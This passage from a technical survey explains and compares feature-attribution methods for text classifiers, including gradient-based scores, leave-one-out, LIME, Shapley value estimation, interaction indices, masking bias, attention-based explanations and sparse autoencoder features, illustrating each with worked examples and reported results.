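| Gradient times input | 29.15 | 1.69 |
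| Integrated gradients | 61.61 | 11.12 |

Here gradient times input clearly beat the plain gradient on questions about a passage, where the answer depends on a short stretch of text. On film reviews, which are closer to ordinary classification, neither differed much from random scores. The test also suits gradient times input, because it sets embeddings to zero and the dot product estimates the effect of that change, while the plain gradient does not estimate the effect of any particular change.

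The evidence is divided, and researchers still use different reductions. *ABLE* uses the dot product because it needs only one forward and one backward pass and its stability is easier to analyse mathematically. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) uses the L1 norm for gradients and the L2 norm for gradient times input, citing Atanasova and colleagues for the latter. This applies a 2020 result to much larger models. A developer looking for shortcuts in a fine-tuned BERT classifier has good reason to use a norm. For a prompted language model, I would test any of these reductions on that model before relying on it.

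### Does a perturbed embedding reveal anything about the token?

Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *What You Read is What You Classify*. They argue that a token is a category, so we can't change it slightly. We can change its embedding slightly, but in their view we learn from this about the components of the vector, not about the token.

They are right that a token cannot change slightly, because raising component 412 by a small amount produces a vector that doesn't correspond to any word. They are also right about single components, since the rotation example shows that the result for each one depends on an arbitrary choice of axes.

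But their conclusion does not follow for changes to the whole vector. The model looks up each token's embedding in a table, so the vector's direction and length are properties of the token. Shrinking the vector by a small fraction t changes the class score by about −t × (gᵢ · xᵢ). This quantity uses all 768 components, and rotating the axes does not affect it. The gradient can also estimate the effect of a token-level change, such as replacing "superb" with "dull". The estimate is the dot product of the gradient with the difference between the two embeddings. It may be poor, because the embeddings are far apart and the gradient can change between them.

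Berman and colleagues use the same idea in their method, which multiplies each token's whole embedding by a trained number between 0 and 1. They argue that a shorter vector for "apple" still means apple but has less influence. They tested this on DNA sequences, not ordinary text. In a network like BERT, the effect would depend on where the multiplication happened. Reducing a vector to a quarter of its length before the first normalisation would have almost no effect, because the normalisation would restore the length.

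The objection is stronger against norms. An L2 norm is the slope in the steepest direction, and there may be no word in that direction. In the two-token example, A's norm of 4.24 matters only if the vocabulary contains a word in roughly that direction from A's embedding. A norm therefore describes the network's behaviour around a token more than the token's own part in the decision. Yet norms were better for finding the planted words in BERT, so a score can help find important tokens even when it doesn't measure their contribution.

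### From word pieces to words

After the embedding components are reduced to one score, that score belongs to a token, which may be only part of a word. Suppose a tokenizer splits "unwatchable" into "un", "watch" and "able", and a map for the class "negative" gives them 0.9, 0.6 and 0. The word "dull" stays whole and scores 1.1. Adding the three scores gives "unwatchable" 1.5, which ranks it above "dull". Taking their maximum gives it 0.9 and taking their mean gives it 0.5, and both rank it below "dull".

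Addition is the natural choice for signed contributions because it keeps the total unchanged. *DePass* (2025), a method whose token scores add up exactly to the output logit, supports merging pieces into words. It also gives a reason to look at the pieces first, because a high score on one piece may mark where the model recognises the whole word.

Adding norms is riskier because they are never negative. If every piece had a meaningless background score of 0.2, a chemical name split into five pieces would get 1.0 and a one-piece word 0.2. Tokenizers tend to split rare words into more pieces, so a map made this way can highlight words just for being rare. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) adds up L1 norms over all the tokens of a source, such as a passage in the prompt, which gives longer sources the same advantage.

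The mean removes this advantage but can hide a decisive piece. If one piece of a five-piece word scores 2 and the rest score 0, the word gets only 0.4. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) averaged the pieces' scores in their maps of French news articles so that readers would see whole words.

The maximum keeps the decisive piece at its full score of 2. *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used it to select words for readers, and *Learning to Explain* (2026) uses it to compare maps with words that people marked. The maximum still favours long words a little, because the highest of five noisy scores tends to be higher than a single one. It can also mislead when scores are signed. A word whose pieces score 0.3 and −2 gets 0.3, so strong evidence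 against the class appears as weak evidence for it. Choosing the piece with the largest absolute score and keeping its sign avoids this, but the word scores no longer add up to the original total.

Rare words can be a problem even when they aren't split into pieces. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) found that changing rare words caused larger shifts in the embedding space than changing common ones. A high score for a rare word may therefore partly reflect its unusual embedding, which no rule for merging pieces can correct.

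Merging scores into words may not make an unreliable map reliable. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) tested this on recordings, where the original scores cover stretches of sound much shorter than a word. The researchers expected merging to smooth out small variations, but for word-based tasks the agreement between maps never rose above 0.6. When they instead altered the sound of a whole word at once, the maps became much more reliable. The equivalent for text is to hide all the pieces of a word together and measure the change in the class score, which gives one number per word, so no merging is needed.

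## Methods that remove or replace words

Removal methods hide words from a text, run the classifier again and compare the outputs. Unlike gradient methods, they need only the class scores, so they work through any online service that returns them. Because they change whole words, they also avoid having to reduce 768 embedding components to one number.

### Leave-one-out

Leave-one-out scores a word by how far the class score falls when only that word is missing.

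aᵢ = f(x) − f(x without word i)

A text of n words takes n + 1 runs of the classifier, one for the full text and one with each word left out. The program can delete the word or replace it with a neutral token.

Suppose a classifier returns 1 if a review contains "excellent", "superb" or both, and 0 otherwise. In a review with both words, deleting either one leaves the other, so the class score stays at 1 and each word gets an attribution score of 0. These zeros are correct for each deletion alone, but they don't show that the review must contain at least one of the words for the classifier to return 1.

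*llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) gives an example of the opposite error, using a function that returns 1 only if two inputs are both present. Removing either input lowers the output by 1, so leave-one-out gives each a score of 1. The method therefore lacks completeness, because the scores add up to 2 although the two inputs together raise the output by only 1.

### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, hides many words at a time. The program makes copies of the text with random words missing and runs the classifier on each copy. It records copy k as a list zₖ, with a 1 for every word it kept and a 0 for every word it hid. It then fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from these lists, choosing the weights w that minimise the following sum.

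Σₖ π(zₖ) × (f(zₖ) − w₀ − w₁zₖ₁ − … − wₙzₖₙ)²

The weight wᵢ becomes the score of word i. The factor π(zₖ) makes copies closer to the full text count more. It is usually exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the full text and the width σ sets how quickly the factor falls with distance.

If only "excellent" and "superb" matter, the review has four possible copies. The classifier returns 0 for the copy with neither word and 1 for the other three. LIME fits a linear model to these copies, and if all four have equal weight, each word scores 0.5. If the full text has weight 1, the copies with one word 0.5 each and the empty copy 0.1, each word scores 0.2. If the empty copy has weight 0, both words score 0, as they do with leave-one-out. The user sets these weights through σ, so how important a redundant word looks depends partly on that choice.

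### Shapley values

Shapley values score each word using a fixed rule from cooperative game theory, which Lloyd Shapley devised to divide a payoff among players. For each subset S of the other words, the program measures how much the class score changes when word i is added to S. The word's Shapley value φᵢ is a weighted average of these changes.

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

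The fraction is the probability that exactly the words in S come before word i when words are added to an empty text one by one in random order. Of the n! possible orders, |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! meet this condition. In every order, the changes in output add up to the difference between the outputs for the full text and the empty one. The averages therefore do too, so Shapley values satisfy completeness. Naudot and colleagues list two more guarantees. Words that have the same effect on every subset get equal scores, and a word that never changes the output gets zero.

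In the redundancy example, whichever word joins first raises the class score from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each word comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 0.5. The map now shows that both words support the label, but not that either alone would have been enough.

The effect of negation is harder to divide between words. Suppose the class score for "positive" is 0 for an empty text, 1 for "good", 0 for "not" and −1 for "not good". Adding "not" to the empty text changes nothing, and adding it when "good" is already present lowers the score from 1 to −1. The Shapley value of "not" is the average of these two changes, 0 and −2, which is −1. Adding "good" to the empty text raises the score by 1, and adding it when "not" is already present lowers the score by 1, so its Shapley value is 0.

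The −1 for "not" is correct in that "not" made the phrase negative. The 0 for "good" is misleading, because a word that the classifier ignored would get the same score, and "not" has no effect without "good". Leave-one-out gives "not" −2 and "good" −1, which add up to −3 for a phrase that scores −1.

### Interaction scores

An interaction score applies to a combination of words. The simplest score for a pair is the effect of removing or replacing both words together, minus the sum of the effects of doing so to each word alone.

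I = f(both words) − f(first word only) − f(second word only) + f(neither)

For "not good", this is −1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = −2. "Good" alone adds 1, "not" alone adds 0, and combining them subtracts 2.

| Example | Leave-one-out | Shapley values | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either word is enough | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | −1 |
| Both words are necessary | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | +1 |
| "not" and "good" | −2 and −1 | −1 and 0 | −2 |

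Two words have the same Shapley values whether either one is enough to produce the output or both are necessary, even though deleting one word would change the output only in the second case. Their interaction scores have opposite signs in the two cases.

Longer texts need a rule for averaging the interaction over the surrounding words. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) averages over random orders, as Shapley values do. *Faith-Shap* (2022) applies several such indices to a negative review whose writer rented a film for easy entertainment and got a headache instead. Its own index gives "instead" −0.321, "headache" −0.205 and the pair +0.252. The pair's value is positive because the evidence in the two words overlaps, not because the pair sounds favourable. Together the words lower the score by about 0.27, rather than the 0.53 that their separate values add up to.

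### Sampling instead of 2ⁿ runs

A text of n words has 2ⁿ subsets, because each word can be present or absent. The sample review "Dull plot, superb acting." has six tokens, not counting its markers, and so 64 subsets. A 30-word text has about a billion. Computing exact Shapley values for it by running the model on every subset would take four months at ten milliseconds per run. The film reviews that Zafar and colleagues used averaged 232 words, and a text of that length has about 7 × 10⁶⁹ subsets.

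Programs therefore estimate Shapley values from a sample. One way is to draw random orders of the words, add the words to an empty text in each order, and average how much the classifier's score changes when each word is added. Each order takes about one run of the classifier per word, so 25 orders of a 232-word review take about 5,800 runs.

Lundberg and Lee introduced the SHAP family of methods in 2017. It includes a faster estimator, KernelSHAP, which fits a linear model to masked texts, as LIME does, but enforces completeness and gives each subset of s words the following weight:

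(n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)]

Here C(n, s) is the number of subsets of size s. With these weights, a regression over all the subsets gives the exact Shapley values. KernelSHAP uses a sample of the subsets, and each run of the classifier helps estimate every word's score. Zafar and colleagues followed the SHAP software's rule of 2n + 2,048 masked texts, which is 2,512 runs for a 232-word review.

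The formula gives more weight to very small and very large subsets. If a program draws subsets of a 100-word text in proportion to these weights, about a fifth of the draws keep only one word or hide only one. Leverage SHAP, as *RelShap* (2026) describes it, instead gives every subset size about the same chance and then picks a random subset of that size. These chances are based on the leverage score, a statistical measure of how much one data point can influence a regression. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that each subset of size s has a score of 1/C(n, s), where C(n, s) is the number of subsets of that size, so the scores for every size add up to the same total.

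Another improvement is to pair each mask with its complement, which hides the words the first mask kept. *Shapley Values* (2025) proves that this pairing makes KernelSHAP's estimates less variable. *Adalina* (2026) finds that in a related family of estimators, pairing reduces the error only under a condition that depends on the function.

### Variation between runs

Because the masks are random, two runs on the same text and model can give different maps. Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, measured the differences on 500 Yelp restaurant reviews with a fine-tuned BERT classifier. They computed each review's map five times with different random seeds and compared how the runs ranked the tokens.

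| Estimator | Rank correlation between runs | Tokens shared in the top five | Seconds per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 masks | 0.04 | 0.4 | 2 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 masks | 0.16 | 1.1 | 3 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 masks | 0.37 | 2.5 | 33 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 masks | 0.63 | 3.7 | 123 |
| 25 random orders | 0.84 | 3.4 | 184 |

With 200 masks, a typical number in earlier research, two runs shared only about one of their five highest-scoring tokens. With 2,000 masks, close to what the SHAP software's rule gives, half of the top five still depended on chance. Random orders were the most consistent on these reviews, but on a dataset of sentence pairs, KernelSHAP with 8,000 masks was as consistent and took less time.

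Rankings were less stable for longer texts, and the decline was clear by 20 tokens. Yang and colleagues suggest that single words and short phrases can have large effects in text, and that a sample of masks from a long text misses many of the combinations that matter. They also warn against judging stability by the average squared difference between two runs' scores, which was almost zero with 25 masks even though the rankings were nearly unrelated.

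LIME's explanations also vary from run to run. *S-LIME* (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one case from a table of breast cancer data, and even the top three features came out in different orders. *BayLIME* (2020) notes that querying the model fewer times, the obvious way to speed LIME up, makes the disagreement worse.

Fixing the random seed would make a map repeatable without making it more accurate. Yang and colleagues trained a second BERT model to predict the Shapley values from the text, using 25-order estimates as training data. It takes less than 50 milliseconds per text and always gives the same values for the same text. But it can make the same mistake every time, and developers must train a new model for every classifier. Showing the uncertainty is a more open approach. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) proposes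 never drawing the same mask twice, which makes it possible to estimate the variance of each word's score. Zafar and colleagues reduced the variation by hiding whole sentences instead of tokens.

When a prompted language model generates its answer by random sampling, the same masked text can produce different outputs. Naudot and colleagues show that completeness then fails, because the intermediate outputs no longer cancel when the changes along an order are added. Storing the first output for each subset and reusing it restores completeness, although the stored output is still one random draw. For classification, a developer can avoid the problem by using the model's score for the label's token instead of a sampled answer.

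### Interactions in long texts

Interactions take even more computation to estimate than single-word scores. A 232-word review has 26,796 pairs of words, and the number of combinations grows quickly with larger groups. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) report in *SPEX* that earlier indices worked only up to about 20 inputs, while their method reaches about 1,000.

The running example in the SPEX paper is the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Single-word methods give both "never" and "fails" positive scores, because hiding "never" leaves "Her acting fails to impress", which the classifier scores as negative. SPEX instead gives a positive score to the two words as a pair.

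SPEX writes the classifier's output as a sum of terms, one for each group of words, and assumes that most terms are close to zero. It chooses masks that combine many terms into each total. Because few terms are large, most totals contain at most one of them. Planned changes to the masks flip the large term's sign depending on which words are in its group, and an error-correcting code identifies the group from the pattern of signs. The method can fail if many interactions between words are large, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) supports SPEX's assumption, finding that only a small fraction of interactions in language models were relatively large.

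For 100 inputs, SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut this about tenfold with *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a large group of words interacts strongly, its smaller subgroups usually do too. Decision trees learn such patterns well, so ProxySPEX trains a set of trees to imitate the model on masked texts and extracts the interactions from the trees. On film reviews of 256 to 512 words and three other datasets, it predicted the model's output on new masked texts about 15% to 25% better than a linear model with one weight per word. The smallest number of model runs in that comparison was 4,096, for a 256-word text.

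A map that predicts more accurately is not necessarily easier to read. Butler and colleagues needed about 200 terms to keep nearly all of ProxySPEX's accuracy, and Kang and colleagues concede that going through interactions by hand can be slow. Interaction scores are most useful for answering a specific question, such as whether a classifier treated "never fails" as a unit.

### Texts with holes

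A review with half its words missing is unlike anything in an ordinary classifier's training data, so its score may partly reflect the damage to the text. All these methods assume instead that hiding a word only takes away its information. The map also depends on what replaces the hidden words. *GLIME* (2023) found that changing the replacement changed which features LIME ranked highest, even with more than 2,000 samples.

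*Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) measured how much missing words affect BERT classifiers on three datasets. Deleting one word, as leave-one-out does, lowered accuracy by 1 to 5 percentage points. LIME's masked texts, with about half of the words missing, lowered it by 16 to 26 points. Part of this larger drop is expected, because people would also misjudge some reviews if they saw only half of the words. Still, leave-one-out's inputs are clearly much closer to normal text than LIME's.

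An earlier remedy, input marginalisation, replaces the hidden word with plausible alternatives. It uses BERT to generate the replacements w and averages the classifier's probability p over them, weighting each replacement by its likelihood.

aᵢ = log-odds(p(x)) − log-odds(Σ_w P(w | other words) × p(x with w in place of word i))

Pham and colleagues found that BERT's first choice was the original word 49% of the time on film reviews, 60% on sentence pairs and 65% on longer reading passages. In those cases it gave the word an average likelihood of more than 0.8, so the average over replacements came mostly from the unchanged text, which pushed the score towards zero. In "a good stepping stone for director Sprecher", BERT gave "stepping" a likelihood of 0.98, and the word's score was almost zero. On sentence pairs, the scores of such predictable words stayed near zero even after the researchers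 randomised the classifier's final layer. Scores were smaller on average than with leave-one-out on film reviews (0.17 against 0.22) and reading passages (0.02 against 0.09), but the same size on sentence pairs (0.15).

A predictable word arguably adds little information, since the rest of the text already implies it, so a low score is reasonable if the score is meant to measure information. But a developer who wants to know whether the classifier used "stepping" needs a score that depends on the classifier, not on how easily BERT can guess the word.

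Filling the gaps helped more when many words were missing. Pham and colleagues used BERT to fill in the words that LIME masks, then removed the top-scoring 30% of words from the film review data and retrained the classifier. Accuracy fell to 71% with the BERT version and 77% with ordinary LIME, so the BERT version had found more of the informative words. However, its maps agreed no better than ordinary LIME's with the words that people had marked as important.

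Later work tries to train models to handle missing words. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a language model that learned to fill in masked tokens at every position, so its mask token represents missing information. Models trained only to predict the next token learn no such token. This casts doubt on the claim in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) that replacing a word with a mask token avoids unnatural input in large language models.

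Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, correct the classifier's output instead. They define missingness bias as a shift in how often the classifier predicts each class when random parts of the input are missing. If a classifier labels half of all complete reviews negative but 80% of the masked ones, masking is biasing it towards "negative". Their method, MCal, leaves the classifier unchanged and transforms its class scores z into Wz + b. It learns W and b, only six numbers when there are two classes, from masked inputs to reproduce the labels the classifier gave the complete ones. Because the bias depends on how much is missing, they recommend a separate correction for each masking rate.

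MCal takes little compute and needs only the class scores, so it suits models that a developer cannot retrain. It reduced the bias on images, on tables, and on medical questions for Llama-3.1-8B. But a map computed this way explains the corrected classifier, which can give different scores from the one in use. Sridhar and colleagues showed that the correction improved LIME and SHAP maps only for brain scans, so its benefit for maps of text is untested.

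## Attributing decisions to parts of the network

A token map shows which words mattered to a decision but not how the network processed them. Component attribution instead scores parts of the network, such as neurons, attention heads or whole layers. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines both methods as a function that scores each item in a list, whether a token or a component, by its contribution to the output. Techniques for scoring tokens also work on components. A researcher can switch off a neuron and rerun the model, just as leave-one-out hides a word, or can estimate the effect from the slope of the class score with respect to the neuron's activation.

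### What the network detected, and where

Suppose a news classifier labels the sentence "Profit beat forecasts, 27 cents to 24" as sports instead of business. A faithful token map might put most of its weight on "27" and "24". The developer then knows which tokens mattered, but not whether the classifier treated them as a match score, a date or something else. An equally faithful component explanation might list a feature for sports statistics as the main reason for the label. The developer then knows what the network detected, but not whether the numbers or the word "beat" triggered it.

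A component's name also summarises its behaviour over many texts, so it is closer to a global explanation than to a local one. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (Saha, Majumdar and Mitra, 2022) uses "global" for explanations of a model's behaviour in general and "local" for explanations of its behaviour on a single input. A feature that usually responds to match scores may be responding to prices in a particular sentence, and the developer can only find out by checking the tokens.

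### Attention weights as a bridge

Attention weights once looked like an easy way to connect components with tokens, because each weight belongs to both a part of the network and a position in the text. In many classifiers before BERT, an encoder (often an LSTM) turned each token into a vector hₜ, and a single attention layer averaged these vectors into one vector for the whole text.

h = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ

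The weights α are never negative and add up to 1, and the final layer computes the label from h alone. A token with a weight of 0.6 therefore seems to supply 60% of the information the classifier uses. The model computes these weights anyway, so a developer could make a map simply by colouring each word according to its weight.

### The dispute of 2019

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that attention maps mislead. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should produce a different prediction.

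"Attention is not Explanation" compared the ranking of words by attention with rankings by gradient and by leave-one-out, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. With an LSTM encoder, the average correlation with gradients was about 0.4 on the single sentences of SST, 0.37 on IMDB reviews and only about 0.1 on newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball. The correlations with leave-one-out were mostly a little lower. When an encoder that processes each token separately replaced the LSTM, the correlation with gradients rose to at least 0.65 on every classification dataset. The paper suggests that the LSTM lowered the correlations by mixing information from the surrounding words into each token's vector.

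Jain and Wallace acknowledged that a rank correlation also counts the order of the many unimportant words, which adds noise. But that noise should have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out just as much, and those two measures agreed with each other considerably better than either did with attention on nearly every dataset.

To test the second premise, Jain and Wallace kept the encoder's vectors fixed and changed only the attention weights. First they shuffled the weights at random, which often barely changed the output. Then they searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the new ones highlighted "was", yet the output was 0.01 both times. They argued that the two words cannot both be responsible. However, changing the weights did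 change the output for medical records of patients whom the model classified as diabetic, which they attributed to a few words that clearly indicate the disease.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested whether attention weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by their importance to the decision. This is an easier test for attention because it leaves aside whether those vectors correspond to words. They set some weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the label changed. Their classifiers sorted questions by topic and reviews by rating, with five or ten classes. In a model whose last attention layer weighs whole sentences, removing the sentence with the highest weight left the label unchanged in at least 84% of the texts on every dataset. This is partly because several sentences in a text may each be enough to identify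 the label, such as the topic of a question about sport.

They then removed items from the top of the ranking down until the label changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Ranking by the slope of the model's decision with respect to each attention weight usually needed fewer than ranking by the weights themselves. In every model with an encoder, the slope ranking needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. In models with no encoder, where each vector represents just one word, attention did about as well as the slopes or better. This supports Jain and Wallace's suspicion that attention differs from importance because the vectors mix information from several words.

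Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in August with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the correlation results convincing but disputed the second premise on two grounds. First, a trained network learns the parameters that compute its attention weights together with all its other parameters. Weights that a researcher inserts separately for each text do not come from any trained model, so they are not a rival explanation of one. Second, finding another explanation does not refute the original one. A two-class model reduces the 179 tokens of an average IMDB review to a single number, and many different weightings will give the same number.

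They also retrained the model with all the attention weights forced to be equal. Its F1 score (a measure of accuracy) on AG News articles fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. Changing the weights on such a dataset therefore proves little, or in their words, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On the diabetes records, where attention did help, equal weights lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706.

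Next they trained a complete rival model for each dataset, with a loss that rewarded matching the original predictions and using different attention weights.

Loss = difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention

The rivals succeeded, but when predictions were equally close, their weights usually differed less from the originals than the weights Jain and Wallace had found one text at a time. Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave both sets of weights to a simple network that processes each word without its context. On IMDB, its F1 score was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the rival weights. The pattern was similar on SST, but on records of anaemia patients the rival weights worked as well as the originals.

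The last test shows that trained attention picks out words that are useful for the task. It doesn't show that the LSTM labelled a particular review negative because of "waste", as a faithful map must. Jain and Wallace's second argument is also weaker than it looks, because redundant evidence creates rival explanations for any method. Their first argument still holds, and it is the more serious objection to using attention as a token map.

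*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) points out that the positions of both Jain and Wallace and Wiegreffe and Pinter are based mainly on experiments, so they may not hold for other kinds of model. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) reports later tests in which the results also depended on the task. Attention agreed with other importance measures when the model compared two texts, but did not give faithful explanations when the model classified a single text, as most text classifiers do.

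Other researchers tried to correct the attention weights. *Order in the Court* (2021) mentions one correction that accounts for the length of the vector each weight multiplies. For example, a weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.09 to the sum, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5 adds one of length 0.5, so the raw weights rank these two tokens in the wrong order. The paper also cites Bastings and Filippova's question of why anyone needs attention to be faithful when saliency methods already exist.

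### Attention rollout

The mixing problem is worse in a transformer because it has many attention layers. BERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so 144 weights connect the classification marker to each token. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the original tokens.

Rollout averages the heads in each layer into one table of weights W, whose rows show how much each position attends to every other. A transformer also adds each position's old vector to the output of the attention layer, so part of the information stays where it was. Rollout accounts for this by averaging W with the identity matrix I. It then multiplies the resulting tables from all the layers together.

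A = 0.5W + 0.5I

Rollout = A_L × … × A₂ × A₁

An example is a two-layer model with three positions: the marker, "plot" and "superb". In the first layer, "plot" attends only to "superb" and the marker only to itself. In the second, the marker attends only to "plot". The last layer's weights therefore give "plot" a score of 1 and "superb" a score of 0. In the rollout, half of the marker's information comes from itself and half from "plot". Half of the information at "plot" came from "superb" in the first layer, so the two words score 0.25 each.

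Abnar and Zuidema also tried attention flow, which treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and calculates how much could flow from each token to the marker. The narrowest pipe limits the flow along a path through several layers, whereas rollout multiplies the weights along the path.

"Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers" tested attention rollout and attention flow on a small transformer that predicted whether the next verb should be singular or plural. The last layer's raw attention weights had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the effect of blanking out each word, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. Results were much worse for sentiment classification. On 100 sentences from SST-2, with a compressed version of BERT, the correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Gradients are an imperfect standard too, but correlations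 this low give a developer no reason to trust rollout on reviews.

Rollout also produces the same map regardless of which class is being explained. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that it estimates how much each input contributes to the marker's vector, whichever class has the highest score. The maps for "positive" and "negative" are identical, so "dull" and "superb" can both be highlighted with no indication of which class each word supported. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) addresses this by computing class-specific relevance for each head and combining it with gradients before tracing it through the layers. This loses the original appeal of attention weights, which was that they needed no further calculation.

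### Learning the mapping from attention to tokens

*Learning to Explain* introduces ExpNet, which learns from examples how to combine the attention heads, whereas rollout combines them by a fixed rule. ExpNet uses only BERT's last layer. For each token, it takes the 12 attention weights from the classification marker to the token and the 12 from the token to the marker. A small network with 16 hidden units turns these 24 weights into a score between 0 and 1, and ExpNet marks the token as important if the score is above 0.5.

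ExpNet's training data consisted of texts in which the words that justify the label were marked. People marked the words in a hate speech dataset, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked them in film reviews and ungrammatical sentences. ExpNet was trained on two of the tasks and tested on the third, against words that people had marked or checked. The table shows F1 scores for agreement with those words.

| Method | Film reviews | Ungrammatical sentences | Hate speech |
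|---|---|---|---|
| Random marking | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| Attention in the last layer | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Attention rollout | 0.133 | 0.347 | 0.356 |
| Best existing method | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

ExpNet had the highest F1 score on all three tasks, but the comparison favored it because the existing methods had to mark the same number of tokens in every text of a dataset, while ExpNet could vary the number. On ungrammatical sentences, random marking beat all the existing methods, which suggests that the F1 score depends heavily on how many tokens a method marks. On a measure based only on the ranking of tokens, some gradient methods did slightly better than ExpNet on two of the tasks.

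The larger problem is that ExpNet learns plausibility. It is trained to predict the words that a person or a language model would mark, and the class score plays no part in that target. If a classifier labelled reviews by their full stops, ExpNet could still highlight "superb" if the heads processed the word as they usually process words that people mark. *Learning to Explain* defends this choice by arguing that faithfulness tests create unnatural texts by removing words. That criticism of the tests is fair, but agreement with people still isn't evidence about the classifier. ExpNet's scores are also unsigned, so a reader can't see whether a word counted for or against the label.

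### Sparse autoencoder features

Attention heads and single neurons are hard to label because networks represent more features than they have neurons, and one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder, a small extra network, is meant to separate these features. It is trained to rebuild each vector from one layer of the model by combining only a few features from a long list.

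h = the k largest entries of (Ex + b), with the rest set to zero

x ≈ Dh + c

Here x is the model's vector at one token, h lists the feature activations, and training adjusts E, D, b and c to bring the rebuilt vector as close to x as possible. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) applies a sparse autoencoder to a BERT classifier that sorts AG News articles into world, sports, business, and science and technology. The autoencoder converts each 768-component vector into 6,144 features, at most 8 of which can be active at any token.

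A feature starts out as an unlabeled number. To find out what it stands for, the researchers run many articles through the model and look at the tokens where the feature is most active. One feature was active on sports statistics, another on mentions of two Nintendo consoles, and another on discussion of hostages. Weaker activations were often less consistent. A feature whose strongest examples were all about the Space Shuttle was also weakly active on "shuttled" in an article unrelated to space.

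Their tool, SAEfarer, displays these examples and helps users choose which of the 6,144 features to look at. A user picks a predicted label and a true label, and the tool ranks each feature by the share of its articles that have both. Choosing "business" as the prediction and "science and technology" as the truth lists first the features most associated with that mistake. Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge that the rankings show only correlation. The sports-statistics feature would rank highly for "sports" even if the classifier's later layers did not use it. To learn whether the feature matters, a developer would have to switch it off and check whether the class score changes.

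Five PhD students who study interpretability tried SAEfarer in two-hour sessions, which included 30 minutes of free exploration of the news model. The tool showed short snippets around the most active token, and the students commonly asked to see the whole article. Without it, they couldn't always tell what a feature represented, or whether an apparent error by the classifier was really a wrong label in the data. Most of them also wanted to see all the features active in a text, but SAEfarer presents one at a time. Because the study had five participants, all specialists, it can suggest improvements to the tool but can't show how well ordinary users would understand it.

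Both requests are for ways to trace components back to the text. Showing every active feature would give users a lot to read, since a 40-token article has 320 activations, though the same feature can appear at several tokens. Seeing the whole article matters because a feature's activation at one token also depends on the others. When a user copied a snippet into the tool's test box, the feature sometimes behaved differently because the words that had helped to activate it were missing. The highlighted token therefore shows where the feature activated, which may not be where the evidence was. To find the evidence, a developer could compute an ordinary token map for the feature's activation instead of the class score.

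### Direct attribution to components

In a transformer, each attention head and feed-forward unit adds its own vector to a running total at each position. The score of an output token is the dot product of the final total with that token's row of output weights. If the scaling in the last normalisation is held constant, the score splits into one term per component.

score = w · (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K) = w · r₁ + w · r₂ + … + w · r_K

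Here r₁ to r_K are the vectors that the components added. This method, direct logit attribution, gives each component a signed contribution. The contributions add up to the score, apart from any constants.

Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, used attribution to compare an ordinary language model with models he had built to be easier to read. After "The cat is much bigger", the models predict "than". The ordinary model spread that prediction over about 1,200 effective contributors, a measure of how widely the total is shared. The readable model spread it over about 31, and a version with one more constraint over about 15.

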